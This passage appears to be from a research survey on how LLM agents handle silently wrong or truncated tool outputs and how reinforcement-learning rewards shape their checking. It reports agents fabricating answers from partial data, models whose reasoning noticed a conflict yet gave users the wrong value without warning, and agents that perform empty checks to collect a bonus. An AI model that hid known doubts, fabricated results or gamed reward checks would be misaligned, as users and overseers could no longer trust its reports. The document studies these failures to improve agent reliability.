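Truncation directly tests whether agents gather evidence, because many tools let them request the rest of a long result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to services like project trackers and code hosts, and that shortens long results to fit a length limit. Results exceeded a limit of 8,000 tokens for 37 percent of requests for the larger units of work in a project tracker and 28 percent of requests for proposed code changes. No agent in the logs ever asked for a second part.

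The rate of exactly zero comes from one piece of software, and the researchers could not confirm it elsewhere. Two outside teams ran the same analysis pipeline on their own logs, but their data covered only other findings. The measure also counts only explicit requests for the next part. An agent that reads a shortened list of files and then runs a narrower search would count as not having asked, even though it gathered more evidence, possibly in a better way.

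Kumar and Pandey (2026) use broader categories in *TurnCost*. They searched coding agents' runs for notices that a result had been truncated, then classified the agent's next step as a narrower query, an identical retry, the end of the run or something else. A narrower query is a sensible response to a long list, whereas an identical retry will probably return the same truncated result.

Long results were also rare in Kumar and Pandey's sample of 600 runs. The median tool result had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and the software that ran it, and only about the longest 1 percent had many thousands of tokens. The effect of agents not asking for more therefore depends on the task. An agent that reads a project tracker may get a truncated result in a third of its calls, while one that edits code may seldom get one.

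Stopping after the first part of an output does no harm if the answer is in that part. Petrova and colleagues gave five models a description of a software bug and a list of files that always included the right one. The models picked the right file in 82 to 94 percent of cases when the files were in the order the search tool returned them. Reordering the lists so that the right file came first far more often made no significant difference. But in the full set of 500 bugs, a simple text search left the right file off the list 221 times. The models can find the right file anywhere in the part they read, but nothing in the list shows when that file is missing.

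### Correcting the answer

Yang and colleagues used two rates to measure how often agents fail to correct a wrong tool output. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the planted wrong value, among runs in which the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate is better evidence that agents trust tools too much, because the model can usually answer those items correctly without the tool. A high adoption rate may instead reflect that the model lacked the information the tool was meant to provide.

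The averages over 14 models are for P1, the most believable kind of wrong output for each tool:

| Tool | Correct answers without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarises documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of the adoption in the search experiment is reasonable. A model's memory may be out of date, so it should usually adopt a search result that contradicts its memory on a fact that changes often. Adoption was higher for such facts than for ones that never change, but the override rate was above 50 percent even for facts that never change. All 14 models initially answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

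Agents also accepted some absurd values. When the search results gave the correct answer to an unrelated question, such as 11 for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6 percent of the time. They adopted invented names and extreme numbers or dates 36.9 percent of the time. An invented name looks like an answer to a question about a person, so agents may be checking whether a value is the right kind of answer more than whether it is true.

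The four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the problems without the code executor, but adopted its wrong output on 49 to 60 percent of the problems they could solve. Models adopted wrong outputs less often for addition than for logarithms, and less often when the corruption reversed the sign. When the sign was correct, they adopted about half of the wrong outputs even on problems they could solve. The prompt told the models to use the executor, which may have discouraged them from relying on their own arithmetic.

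No model resisted wrong outputs from all three tools. Meta's Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9 percent of the wrong outputs from the code executor but 67.7 percent of those from the search tool. More capable models did somewhat better with search. On 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49 and 59 percent of the wrong outputs and had override rates between 33 and 40 percent. The override rates are based on a single attempt without the tool and have wide margins of error.

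#### Tool outputs and text in the prompt

The way a wrong value reaches a model can greatly affect how the model treats it. Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same wrong outputs in three ways: as a tool result, as information from the user, and as background text in the prompt.

| Adoption rate | From a tool call | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
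| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For search results and summaries, the source made little difference. For calculations, the models almost never accepted a wrong number from the user but accepted 40 percent of those from the executor. The three versions also differed in whether the agent had a tool and how the conversation went, so the word "tool" alone may not explain the gap. A model without an executor probably does the calculation itself, so it can compare its own answer with the user's.

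This complicates comparisons with the broken-calculator experiment, which put the calculator's result in the prompt. A current model could do very well on that test and still accept a wrong result when it runs a program itself.

#### Longer tasks

Adoption rates varied widely across longer tasks. Three models averaged 58.9 percent on questions that require linking several facts. The rate was 21.5 percent on math word problems and 94.7 percent on questions about long stories and articles, where a sub-agent read the text and wrote a report.

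The last figure is the highest in the study, but it is the weakest evidence of carelessness, because the agent had almost no evidence that could have exposed the error. It never saw the document, and the report changed one decisive sentence to support a plausible wrong option. The override rate of 91.9 percent is also hard to interpret here. Each question had four options, and without the report the models chose correctly only 40.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so many of the answers they supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses.

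Yang and colleagues also combined tools in 54 problems that required an agent to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and do a calculation with it. With correct outputs, six models solved more than 98 percent of these problems. When both tools returned wrong outputs, they solved between 20 and 26 percent. An agent that catches only one of the two errors still gets the wrong answer.

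#### When the data is incomplete

Kaynar and colleagues sorted the final answers of four agents into three groups: correct answers, honest failures and fabrications. They count any wrong or unsupported claim as a fabrication, even when the agent accepted a truncated output and correctly added up the half of the rows it received. In an honest failure, the agent says that it couldn't get the data or gives no result.

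| | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By fault** | | | |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| **By model, over all nine faults** | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
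| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

Agents that were refused access to a file rarely found the answer, but they usually admitted that they hadn't. Agents that received partial data found the answer more often, but they also made false claims more than twice as often. Excluding runs in which the fault never occurred or changed nothing, the rate of false claims with partial data could be as high as about 56 percent.

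A further experiment supports the idea that the content of the output causes the false claims. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only what the agent received. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2 percent of runs, an empty result in 19.8 percent, and a message that the data was unavailable in 16.0 percent. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25 percent with partial data to zero with the unavailability message. For the small Llama model, it fell only from 37 to 33 percent, so a clear message helps little if the agent generally handles failures badly.

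The two Llama models failed more often than the others, but many of their failures involved no false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but made false claims more than three times as often, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent might adopt a wrong output because it noticed nothing, or because it noticed a conflict and trusted the tool anyway. Yang and colleagues looked for evidence in the reasoning that models wrote before their final answers. They did this only for runs in which the agent adopted the wrong value. Two Qwen3 models made their full reasoning available:

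| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Final answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

With the code executor, these models nearly always noticed that something didn't fit, and most of the time they had written down the correct value. They still reported the executor's number, usually without a warning. Being better at spotting errors would not have helped in these runs.

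The two GPT models in the analysis mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4 to 15 percent of runs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out a brief doubt, and doesn't provide them for every run. The label is also broad, since a remark about rounding or formatting counted as a conflict.

These rates describe only the runs that went wrong. Qwen3-235B reported the code executor's wrong number in about one run in five. The analysis doesn't show how often a model gives the right answer after noticing a conflict.

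The model may have a fairly good reason to trust the executor. Qwen3-30B gets about 12 percent of these problems wrong without a tool, and a normal executor is almost never wrong. If the two disagree and the model has no other evidence, the executor is more likely to be right. But a model that knows 5 plus 7 can't be negative does have other evidence, and it could run a test program to find out which answer is right. Trusting the executor also doesn't justify hiding the conflict from the user.

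Across the search and code experiments, agents warned the user in 4.2 percent of the answers that contained a wrong value. About two thirds of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3 percent of such answers after a search. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5 percent. A user reading a typical model's answers would therefore almost never learn that there had been a conflict, even when the model had written about it in its reasoning.

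Yang and colleagues also tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could tell correct outputs of the code executor from corrupted ones. They trained one probe for each of three models, using activity recorded just after the executor's first output. The probes scored 0.997, 0.993 and 1.000, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

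The models thus contained the information needed to separate the two kinds of output, but this doesn't prove that they recognised the errors. A probe can use any feature that differs between the groups. For instance, half of the corrupted outputs had the wrong sign, and multiplying a number by an arbitrary factor often adds decimal places. The probes might have used such traits without any comparison to the right answer. The written reasoning is better evidence that the models noticed the errors, because it states the conflict.

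In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents also completed the task about equally often whether they treated a result as a problem (55.6 percent) or not (55.7 percent). But this comparison mixes different faults, and silent faults were both harder to notice and easier to recover from. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it did somewhat better, though part of that advantage disappeared after controlling for the model.

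### Why many agents still reach the right answer

Agents did much better in the experiment in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*. It started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. It then replaced one tool output that the answer depended on and let the agent continue with accurate tools. Across 3,175 such runs, with three models and six types of replacement, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of those that were judged.

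In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, the agent gave the correct answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. In about 33 percent, it answered correctly and acknowledged the problem. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice well-written statements that were wrong.

A recovery rate of 87.5 percent and an adoption rate of 68 percent seem hard to reconcile, but the agents had very different opportunities to recover:

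| Experiment | How long the fault lasts | Accurate evidence that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | One output | All later tool calls | 87.5% correct |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, silent faults | One output | All later tool calls | 60.4% reach the expected end state, compared with 63.3% when nothing fails |
| Kaynar and colleagues, partial data | Whole run, one source | An alternative route | 39.5% correct |
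| Yang and colleagues, code executor | Whole run | The model's own arithmetic, test programs | 35.5% adopt the wrong value |
| Yang and colleagues, search | Whole run, every search | The model's own knowledge | 68.0% adopt the wrong value |
| Yang and colleagues, reports on long texts | Whole run | Almost none | 94.7% adopt the wrong value |

Each experiment scores something different, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but the pattern is plausible. If one search result is wrong and the next five are right, an agent can reach the correct answer by continuing its work. In the warehouse, an agent might read 380, later open the log to find a delivery date, and base its report on the log, which would make the report right even though the agent hadn't checked anything. If the fault lasted and the agent had no other reason to open the log, it would report 380. The contrast between temporary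 and persistent faults in *Don't Blindly Trust It* supports this explanation.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* also makes recovery more likely by using only questions that the model had already answered correctly with working tools. The model may have known some of the answers from memory. Kaynar and colleagues did not filter their tasks this way, so their agents would have failed some of them even with working tools.

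Studies also seem to disagree about how much silent faults reduce agents' performance, because they score agents differently. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, silent faults barely reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. Only a missing tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9 percent. The same paper notes that in ToolMaze, the collection of tasks with alternative tools, recovery fell most after silent failures. Accuracy on the retail tasks in PlanBench-XL was also lowest with silent failures. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* judged completion by comparing the final state of files, bookings and accounts. If an agent only reads a wrong stock count and repeats it to a customer, the task counts as completed because the state of the warehouse is unchanged, even though the customer received a wrong answer.

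The experiments also differ on whether the model or the fault matters more. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases across conditions, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 71 to 78 percent. Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model did, though the two factors explained only about 6 and 4 percent. Their faults also varied more, because they included some with explicit errors. Their models' success rates ranged from 18.9 to 67.6 percent. A better model is more likely to find the right answer, but when it fails, the type of fault still affects whether it reports the failure or presents a wrong number as fact.

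## When reward makes checking worthwhile

Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns reward, so an agent learns to open the shipment log only if doing so raises its reward on average. Checking may not raise reward, even when the tool is sometimes wrong, because it takes time and a careless check can lead the agent to drop a correct answer.

### The break-even fault rate

Let *p* be the fault rate, meaning the chance that the stock tool's output is wrong, and let *R* be the reward for success. Each check subtracts *c* from the agent's total reward. If the output is wrong, the check leads to a corrected answer with probability *d*. If the output is right, the check has probability *f* of making the agent reject it and fail.

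An agent that accepts every output succeeds only when the output is right, so it can expect a reward of $(1-p)R$. An agent that checks every output can expect $pdR + (1-p)(1-f)R - c$. Checking therefore pays when

$$p\,d\,R > c + (1-p)\,f\,R$$

The left side is the reward from corrected faults. The right side is the cost of the check plus the reward lost by rejecting correct outputs. Solving for *p* gives the break-even fault rate:

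$$p^* = \frac{c + fR}{(d+f)R}$$

With *R* = 1, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.01, this is 0.04/0.83, or about 4.8 percent.

| Fault rate | Reward for accepting everything | Reward for checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.700 | 0.909 |
| 4.8% | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.958 |

An agent trained on tool outputs that are wrong 30 percent of the time has good reason to check every output, but this habit increases failures when only 1 percent are wrong. Among 1,000 outputs, checking corrects 8 of the 10 wrong ones but makes the agent reject about 30 correct ones, so failures rise from 10 to about 32.

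False rejections matter more here than the penalty for checking. Without that penalty, the break-even rate would only fall to 3.6 percent, but if checks never led to a false rejection, it would fall to 1.25 percent. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), a model supervising an agent rejected a correct answer more than once because the agent hadn't clicked on an item to inspect its details. That did no harm, but other false rejections lowered the agent's performance or made it fail.

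### Higher stakes

Raising *R* alone barely changes the break-even rate, because a larger reward increases the gain from each corrected fault and the loss from each false rejection by the same factor. With these numbers, the rate stays above 3.6 percent however large *R* is.

The break-even fault rate changes if a wrong action is worse than no action. Suppose a tool returns a supplier's bank details. Paying the right account earns a reward of 1, refusing to pay earns 0, and paying the wrong account loses 20. Correcting a fault now gains 21 instead of 1, while a false rejection still loses 1. The break-even rate drops to 0.04/16.83, or about 0.24 percent (one wrong output in 420). At a fault rate of 1 percent, an agent should accept stock counts for an ordinary report without checking them, but check the bank details before every payment.

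The reward has to contain this asymmetry. If a builder multiplies all rewards on payment tasks by 20, GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is also 20 times larger, and the factor cancels out.

### Choosing an injection rate

Checking everything and checking nothing are not the only options. Suppose half of all wrong outputs have an old date, but only 5 percent of correct ones do. If checks work equally well with and without the old date, the best policy depends on the fault rate:

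| Fault rate | Chance of a fault, old date | Chance of a fault, no old date | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 18% | Check everything |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.5% | Check outputs with an old date |
| 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.2% | Check nothing |

At a fault rate of 30 percent, even an output without an old date has a chance of being wrong well above the break-even rate of 4.8 percent, so the agent gains nothing by looking at dates. Reward favours using the date to decide whether to check only when the fault rate is between about 0.5 and 8.8 percent. Injecting faults at a high rate can therefore make an agent check more but also remove its reason to learn when to check.

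If the fault rate is low, few episodes teach the agent anything about faults. A reasonable compromise is to begin with many faults and finish near the rate expected after deployment. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, raising the share of noisy attempts as the agent adapts, up to half. That may help an agent cope with noise, but it could also leave the agent expecting too much noise. The builder can also vary the rate between episodes and tell the agent how reliable each tool is, so that it learns to adjust.

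The *p* in the formula is the fault rate per output, which can be far lower than the rate per episode. If every episode has nine calls and a tenth of episodes contain one fault, only about 1.1 percent of outputs are wrong. An agent that can't tell which outputs matter would then be right not to check them all.

The difference also affects how to read the experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan trips, making tool calls fail at random with a message that the tool was unavailable, and then tested it with working tools. The model's success rate was roughly stable for training failure rates up to 5 percent but fell clearly at 10 percent, where training was also slower and less stable. At these two rates, 37 and 61 percent of nine-call runs, respectively, would contain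 at least one failure. Wu and colleagues think the failures left too few successful runs to learn from. The tool failures were overt, so the safe limit for silent ones could be different.

Coding agents offer some evidence for selective checking. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score each action an agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model chose one.

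| Method, with the agent MiniMax-M2.7 | Steps verified | Software bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0% | 75.47% | 1.00× |
| Small model, selected steps | 3.43% | 77.20% | 1.09× |
| The agent's own model, every step | 100% | 75.27% | 3.35× |

The small model led by just under two percentage points in bugs fixed, but results varied by about one to two points between runs, so the difference in cost is clearer. On a subset of 202 tasks, one version of the small model raised the share of bugs fixed from 68.48 to 72.28 percent when it intervened at 0.47 percent of steps, but lowered it to 67.16 percent when it intervened at every step. Timing may also matter. In single runs, the agent fixed 76.6 percent of bugs when it verified only the closing phase of its work and 75.0 percent when it verified every fifth step, which required five times as many checks. All these checks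 compared proposed actions, so they are only an analogy for checking tool outputs.

### What a group of eight attempts teaches

Suppose the agent attempts the warehouse task eight times and receives the stale count of 380 each time. The reward is 1 for reporting 142 and 0 for anything else. If the agent accepts the count in all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If it opens the log and reports 142 in one attempt, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. That attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each.

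Clean episodes, in which the tool is right, also teach the agent only when its attempts differ. If the tool returns 142 and all eight attempts report it, the agent learns nothing. If one attempt wrongly rejects that result and reports a different number, its advantage is −2.65. The builder therefore needs enough clean episodes for the agent to sometimes doubt a correct tool.

A small charge for checking can upset the balance. Suppose the output is correct, seven attempts accept it, and one checks it and also answers correctly. With a charge of 0.01, the rewards are 1 for the seven and 0.99 for the one. The standard deviation is then only about 0.0033, so the attempt that checked gets an advantage of −2.65, as if it had failed completely. (The small constant that implementations add to the denominator would have to be comparable to 0.0033 to make much difference.)

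Dividing by the standard deviation raises the break-even fault rate from 4.8 percent to 62.5 percent. If one attempt in a group of eight checks, its advantage is −2.65 when there is no fault. When there is a fault, its advantage is +2.65 in the 80 percent of cases where the check succeeds and −2.65 in the other 20 percent. These effects balance when $0.6p = 1-p$, where $p$ is the fault rate. The builder can avoid this by leaving out the division, which restores the 4.8 percent rate, or by limiting the number of calls instead of penalizing them, which gives a rate of 3.6 percent.

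### Getting the first successful checks

Reward can strengthen checking only after the agent has checked in some attempt. Suppose the agent opens the log in 1 percent of attempts, and 80 percent of those attempts succeed. If a task has a stale count, a group of eight attempts at it has about a 6 percent chance of including a successful check. Wu and colleagues' default training run went through 1,000 tasks five times, which makes 5,000 groups. If a tenth of those groups had a stale count, about 31 would include a successful check. If the agent opened the log in only 0.1 percent of attempts, about three would.

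Demonstrations can raise the starting rate. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to check misinformation in text and images, uses supervised fine-tuning on examples of verification before GRPO. In the trip-planning experiments, the model with 3 billion parameters solved none of the tasks at first. It solved 12.2 percent after imitating successful runs of a stronger model, and 49.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues used only 1,198 demonstrations so that the model would keep exploring.

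The demonstrations should include runs in which the count matches the log and the agent moves on, as well as some in which the agent sensibly doesn't check. If every demonstration ends with the agent finding a fault, it will learn to expect one.

Easier faults can also help. When Wu and colleagues trained only on hard tasks, the success rate was 25.9 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for easy tasks and 49.9 percent for a mixture. They attribute this to successes on hard tasks being too rare for the model to learn even the basics. For silent errors, an easy fault should be easy to check, but not so obvious that the agent can reject it without checking. An agent can reject an impossible count of 1,420 without opening the log. If the stock tool returns 380 and the complete list of shipments in one response, the agent has to do the subtraction, which is the skill it needs later. The builder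 can then move the shipments to a separate tool.

### Faults that reward guessing

Undetectable faults give a misleading signal. Suppose a customer wants 200 units and the stock tool shows 380, but the warehouse holds only 142. The correct answer to the customer is no, but no available call would reveal the discrepancy.

1. The agent would read exactly the same text if the warehouse really held 380 units, so no attempt can have evidence for a "no".
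2. Attempts that trust the tool answer "yes" and get 0. An attempt that answers "no" for a bad reason, or for none, gets 1.
3. If one attempt in eight guesses "no", its advantage is 2.65, the same as for a genuine check in a detectable case.
4. GRPO reinforces everything the agent wrote in that attempt, including any remark that tools can't be trusted. Since nothing in the text distinguishes this episode from a clean one, the agent becomes more likely to answer "no" in clean episodes too.

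Clean episodes counteract this, because the same guess gets an advantage of −2.65 in them. With one guess per group, training increases distrust only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the episodes that look like this. That could easily happen if a builder corrupts nearly every episode, or corrupts only a recognisable kind of task, such as large orders.

When undetectable faults are rarer, they mainly discourage checking, because the agent loses reward on checks that couldn't have helped. If half of all faults are undetectable, the average *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the break-even fault rate rises from 4.8 to 9.3 percent.

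#### Credit for abstaining

Giving the agent partial credit, *a*, for saying that it doesn't know leaves it less reason to guess against the tool, but can also lead it to abstain in every episode that looks clean. An undetectable fault looks the same to the agent as a clean episode, so it has to abstain in both or in neither. Trusting the tool earns an average reward of $1-p$, so abstaining is better whenever the fault rate, *p*, exceeds $1-a$. With a credit of 0.8, abstaining is better than trusting the tool above a fault rate of 20 percent, whereas guessing against the tool is better than trusting it only above 50 percent.

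The builder could give the credit for abstaining only when the tool was wrong. Abstaining would then earn more expected reward than answering only if the probability that the tool is wrong exceeds $1/(1+a)$, which is at least 50 percent. But the grader would reward a sentence in one episode and reject it in another even though the agent had identical evidence, and the agent can't learn anything useful from that difference.

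Credit for abstaining works better on faults that the agent can detect but not correct. If the stock tool and the log disagree and either could be wrong, guessing succeeds about half the time, so a credit above 0.5 makes abstaining the better choice. The credit must also stay below $1-p$, where $p$ is the fault rate, to keep the agent from abstaining when it has seen no conflict. At a fault rate of 10 percent, any value between 0.5 and 0.9 meets both conditions.

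*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) suggests that abstention depends on having something to observe. Agents received reports of software bugs that no longer existed, so the right response was to abstain from changing the code. Access to a test for the specific bug raised the rate of correct abstention from 65.0 to 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5 to 70.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers removed the project's history and left its software environment unprepared, agents with the ordinary prompt tried to reproduce the bug much less often. For agents explicitly instructed to abstain or fix, the rate of attempts barely changed. These agents were not specially trained to abstain, so reward might change the pattern.

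A simpler remedy for undetectable faults is to exclude the affected episodes from the training update. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains an agent to check claims by searching, does something similar when an outage or a corrupted backend causes a low score, so that training doesn't penalise reasonable tool calls. For silent errors, the builder should exclude only episodes whose faults have no working reference check, because excluding every corrupted episode would remove the ones that teach the agent to check.

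### Rewarding the act of checking

If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent that guessed 142 gets the same reward as one that read the log. *OpenFC* raises this problem for fact-checking, where runs with very different evidence get the same credit for the same verdict. Its reward therefore includes a bonus of at most 0.15 for how the agent uses its tools, on top of at most 1 for the outcome. Runs with too few tool calls get no bonus, so the agent can't earn credit for efficiency by stopping before it has done a basic search.

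The agent may learn to perform checks without using the results. It could open the log, ignore the shipments and still report 380. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that more visible checking doesn't always mean better results. On 500 software bugs, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 percent of tasks and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. The test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one.

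Those two models differ in many other ways, so changing one model's behaviour is a better test. The researchers changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not a significant difference for any model, although the amount of computation changed substantially for three of them. A bonus for writing tests would probably have produced more test files without fixing more bugs.

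A check that finds no error can still be worthwhile. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps that reasoning models took on mathematics problems, and found that about 85 to 95 percent of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. That doesn't by itself show waste, because at the break-even rate of 4.8 percent, a worthwhile check corrects an error only about 4 percent of the time. The stronger evidence of waste is that Long and colleagues reduced the text the models generated by up to 20.3 percent, without lowering accuracy, by stopping rechecks when rechecking had rarely helped in similar situations.

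What a check looks for also matters. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) had agents search for evidence against a proposed action instead of confirming that its conditions held. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, this raised success by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative with the model's thinking mode on, and by 25.2 points with it off. In the warehouse, calling a stale stock tool again would only return 380 again, whereas reading the log could show that 380 was wrong. A bonus for checking should therefore depend on whether the check could have exposed a fault.

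#### Capped bonuses

In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tied such a bonus to whether the agent needed the tool. Their agent judges whether two photographs show the same object and can call image-matching tools. Before training, they ran the base model with and without the tools' results. The training reward then favoured a tool call on examples the model got right only with the results, and a direct answer on examples it got right without them. They also gave some examples a neutral label to keep the rule from becoming too rigid.

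Simply adding this bonus to the reward for a correct answer would let the agent collect it while answering wrongly. Guo and colleagues therefore limit it on wrong answers:

$$r = \begin{cases}\alpha R_{\text{acc}} + B & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \alpha R_{\text{acc}} + \max(\min(B,\delta),-\epsilon) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy, α is its weight, *B* combines the rewards for tool use and correct formatting, and δ and ε are small constants. The agent called a tool on 12.13 percent of examples and reached 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 75.8 percent for a model trained without tools. It called tools more often on examples that the base model got wrong. Without the labels for when a tool would help, the agent called a tool on 30.68 percent of examples and its accuracy fell by 1.31 points.

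A cap doesn't fully prevent empty checks under GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts wrongly report 380, but four opened the log and got a bonus of 0.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, however small the bonus is. Giving no positive bonus on wrong answers avoids this particular problem. When Guo and colleagues tried that, accuracy fell by only 0.47 points.

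#### Rules for the whole run

Another approach scores the order and content of an agent's tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules in a formal language, for example that every search must eventually lead to a citation. A program computes the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. The GRPO reward gives this score a weight of 0.5, and gives 0.25 each to answer correctness and similarity to a reference run.

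A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on short arithmetic procedures and tested on longer ones. Accuracy rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent and the rule score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Rewarding a model for following a procedure therefore doesn't have to increase tool calls. The reward combined three parts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone. The tools always returned correct results, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could catch wrong ones. Accuracy on one type of task stayed at 0 percent because the model never completed enough of the procedure to earn a useful reward signal.

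Rules can also reward the wrong thing. Elkoussy and Perez used a grounding rule to evaluate models, though not to train them. The rule requires every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool output. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to look up. In the warehouse, the rule would also accept the wrong count of 380, since the stock tool returned it, and reject the correct 142 if the agent had worked it out by subtraction.

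Detailed rewards may also transfer poorly. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on travel planning. It solved 62.8 percent of the planning tasks when they rewarded many separate aspects of a plan, and 60.9 percent when they rewarded only complete success. On unrelated search questions, the model's average score was 41.9 percent before reinforcement learning. It fell to 36.7 percent with the detailed reward and 38.7 percent with the success-only reward, but rose to 42.9 percent with a reward for a few broad criteria.

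A better rule for silent errors would cover how the agent uses the evidence. If the tool's stock count contradicts the full log, the answer must not present that count as fact. The emulator can check the answer against its own records even if the agent never opened the log, so the agent gets no reward for merely opening it. Because a refusal would also satisfy the rule, a correct answer must receive more reward than compliance alone.

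## Whether training on wrong outputs teaches agents to cross-check

A higher score on tasks with faulty tools is not enough to show that training taught an agent to cross-check. An agent that reports fewer wrong stock counts after training may have learned to check the shipment log, but it may also have learned to doubt the stock tool or to do warehouse tasks better.

### What would count as proof

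Convincing evidence would show four things about the trained agent:

1. When a fault is present, it makes more checks that could expose the fault.
2. It adopts fewer wrong values and gives more right answers or justified warnings.
3. It rarely rejects correct outputs.
4. It does all this with kinds of fault that were absent from training, and with real tools.

A hypothetical example with four warehouse agents shows why no single measure is enough. In this example, when an agent opens the log, it corrects a wrong count 80 percent of the time and rejects a correct count 3 percent of the time.

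| Agent | Opens the log, count wrong | Opens the log, count right | Reports the wrong count | Rejects a correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 92% | Under 1% |
| Learned to check | 80% | 40% | 36% | About 1% |
| Learned to doubt | 10% | 10% | 46% | About 50% |
| Learned to repeat the call | 10% | 10% | 92% | Under 1% |

The agent that learned to doubt halved its adoption rate without checking more often. Only its behaviour with correct counts shows that it learned to doubt rather than to cross-check. The agent that learned to repeat the call makes more tool calls than before, but gains nothing from them if the fault lasts.

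An agent can open the log more often for wrong counts than for correct ones only if it can see a difference beforehand, such as an old date. Without such a clue, a good agent opens the log equally often for both, and its behaviour differs only after it finds a conflict. A study should therefore report checks separately for faulty and clean episodes, along with what the agent did next.

Two tests of tool-using agents offer suitable measures of cross-checking. *When Tools Lie* (2026) counts a behavioural check when a model repeats the disputed computation, uses a different cross-check or calls a formal verifier. It would be useful to count repeated computations separately, since they don't expose a lasting fault. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) argues that an evaluation has to track what was corrupted, what evidence the agent could get afterwards and which answer it adopted. Its benchmark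 changes the tool's reply but leaves the source data alone, and it runs every task in a clean and a corrupted version. It also includes repeated corruption, so a check can return false evidence too.

Studies have to report adoption together with accuracy, because an agent can avoid the wrong value by failing to answer. Yang and colleagues showed this with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Mild steering reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted the code executor's wrong number from 58 to 45 percent of problems, and raised its accuracy on those problems from 23 to 29 percent. The strongest steering reduced adoption to 3 percent, but accuracy fell to 2 percent. Even with a working executor, the strongly steered model solved only 10 percent of the problems, down from 100 percent without steering.

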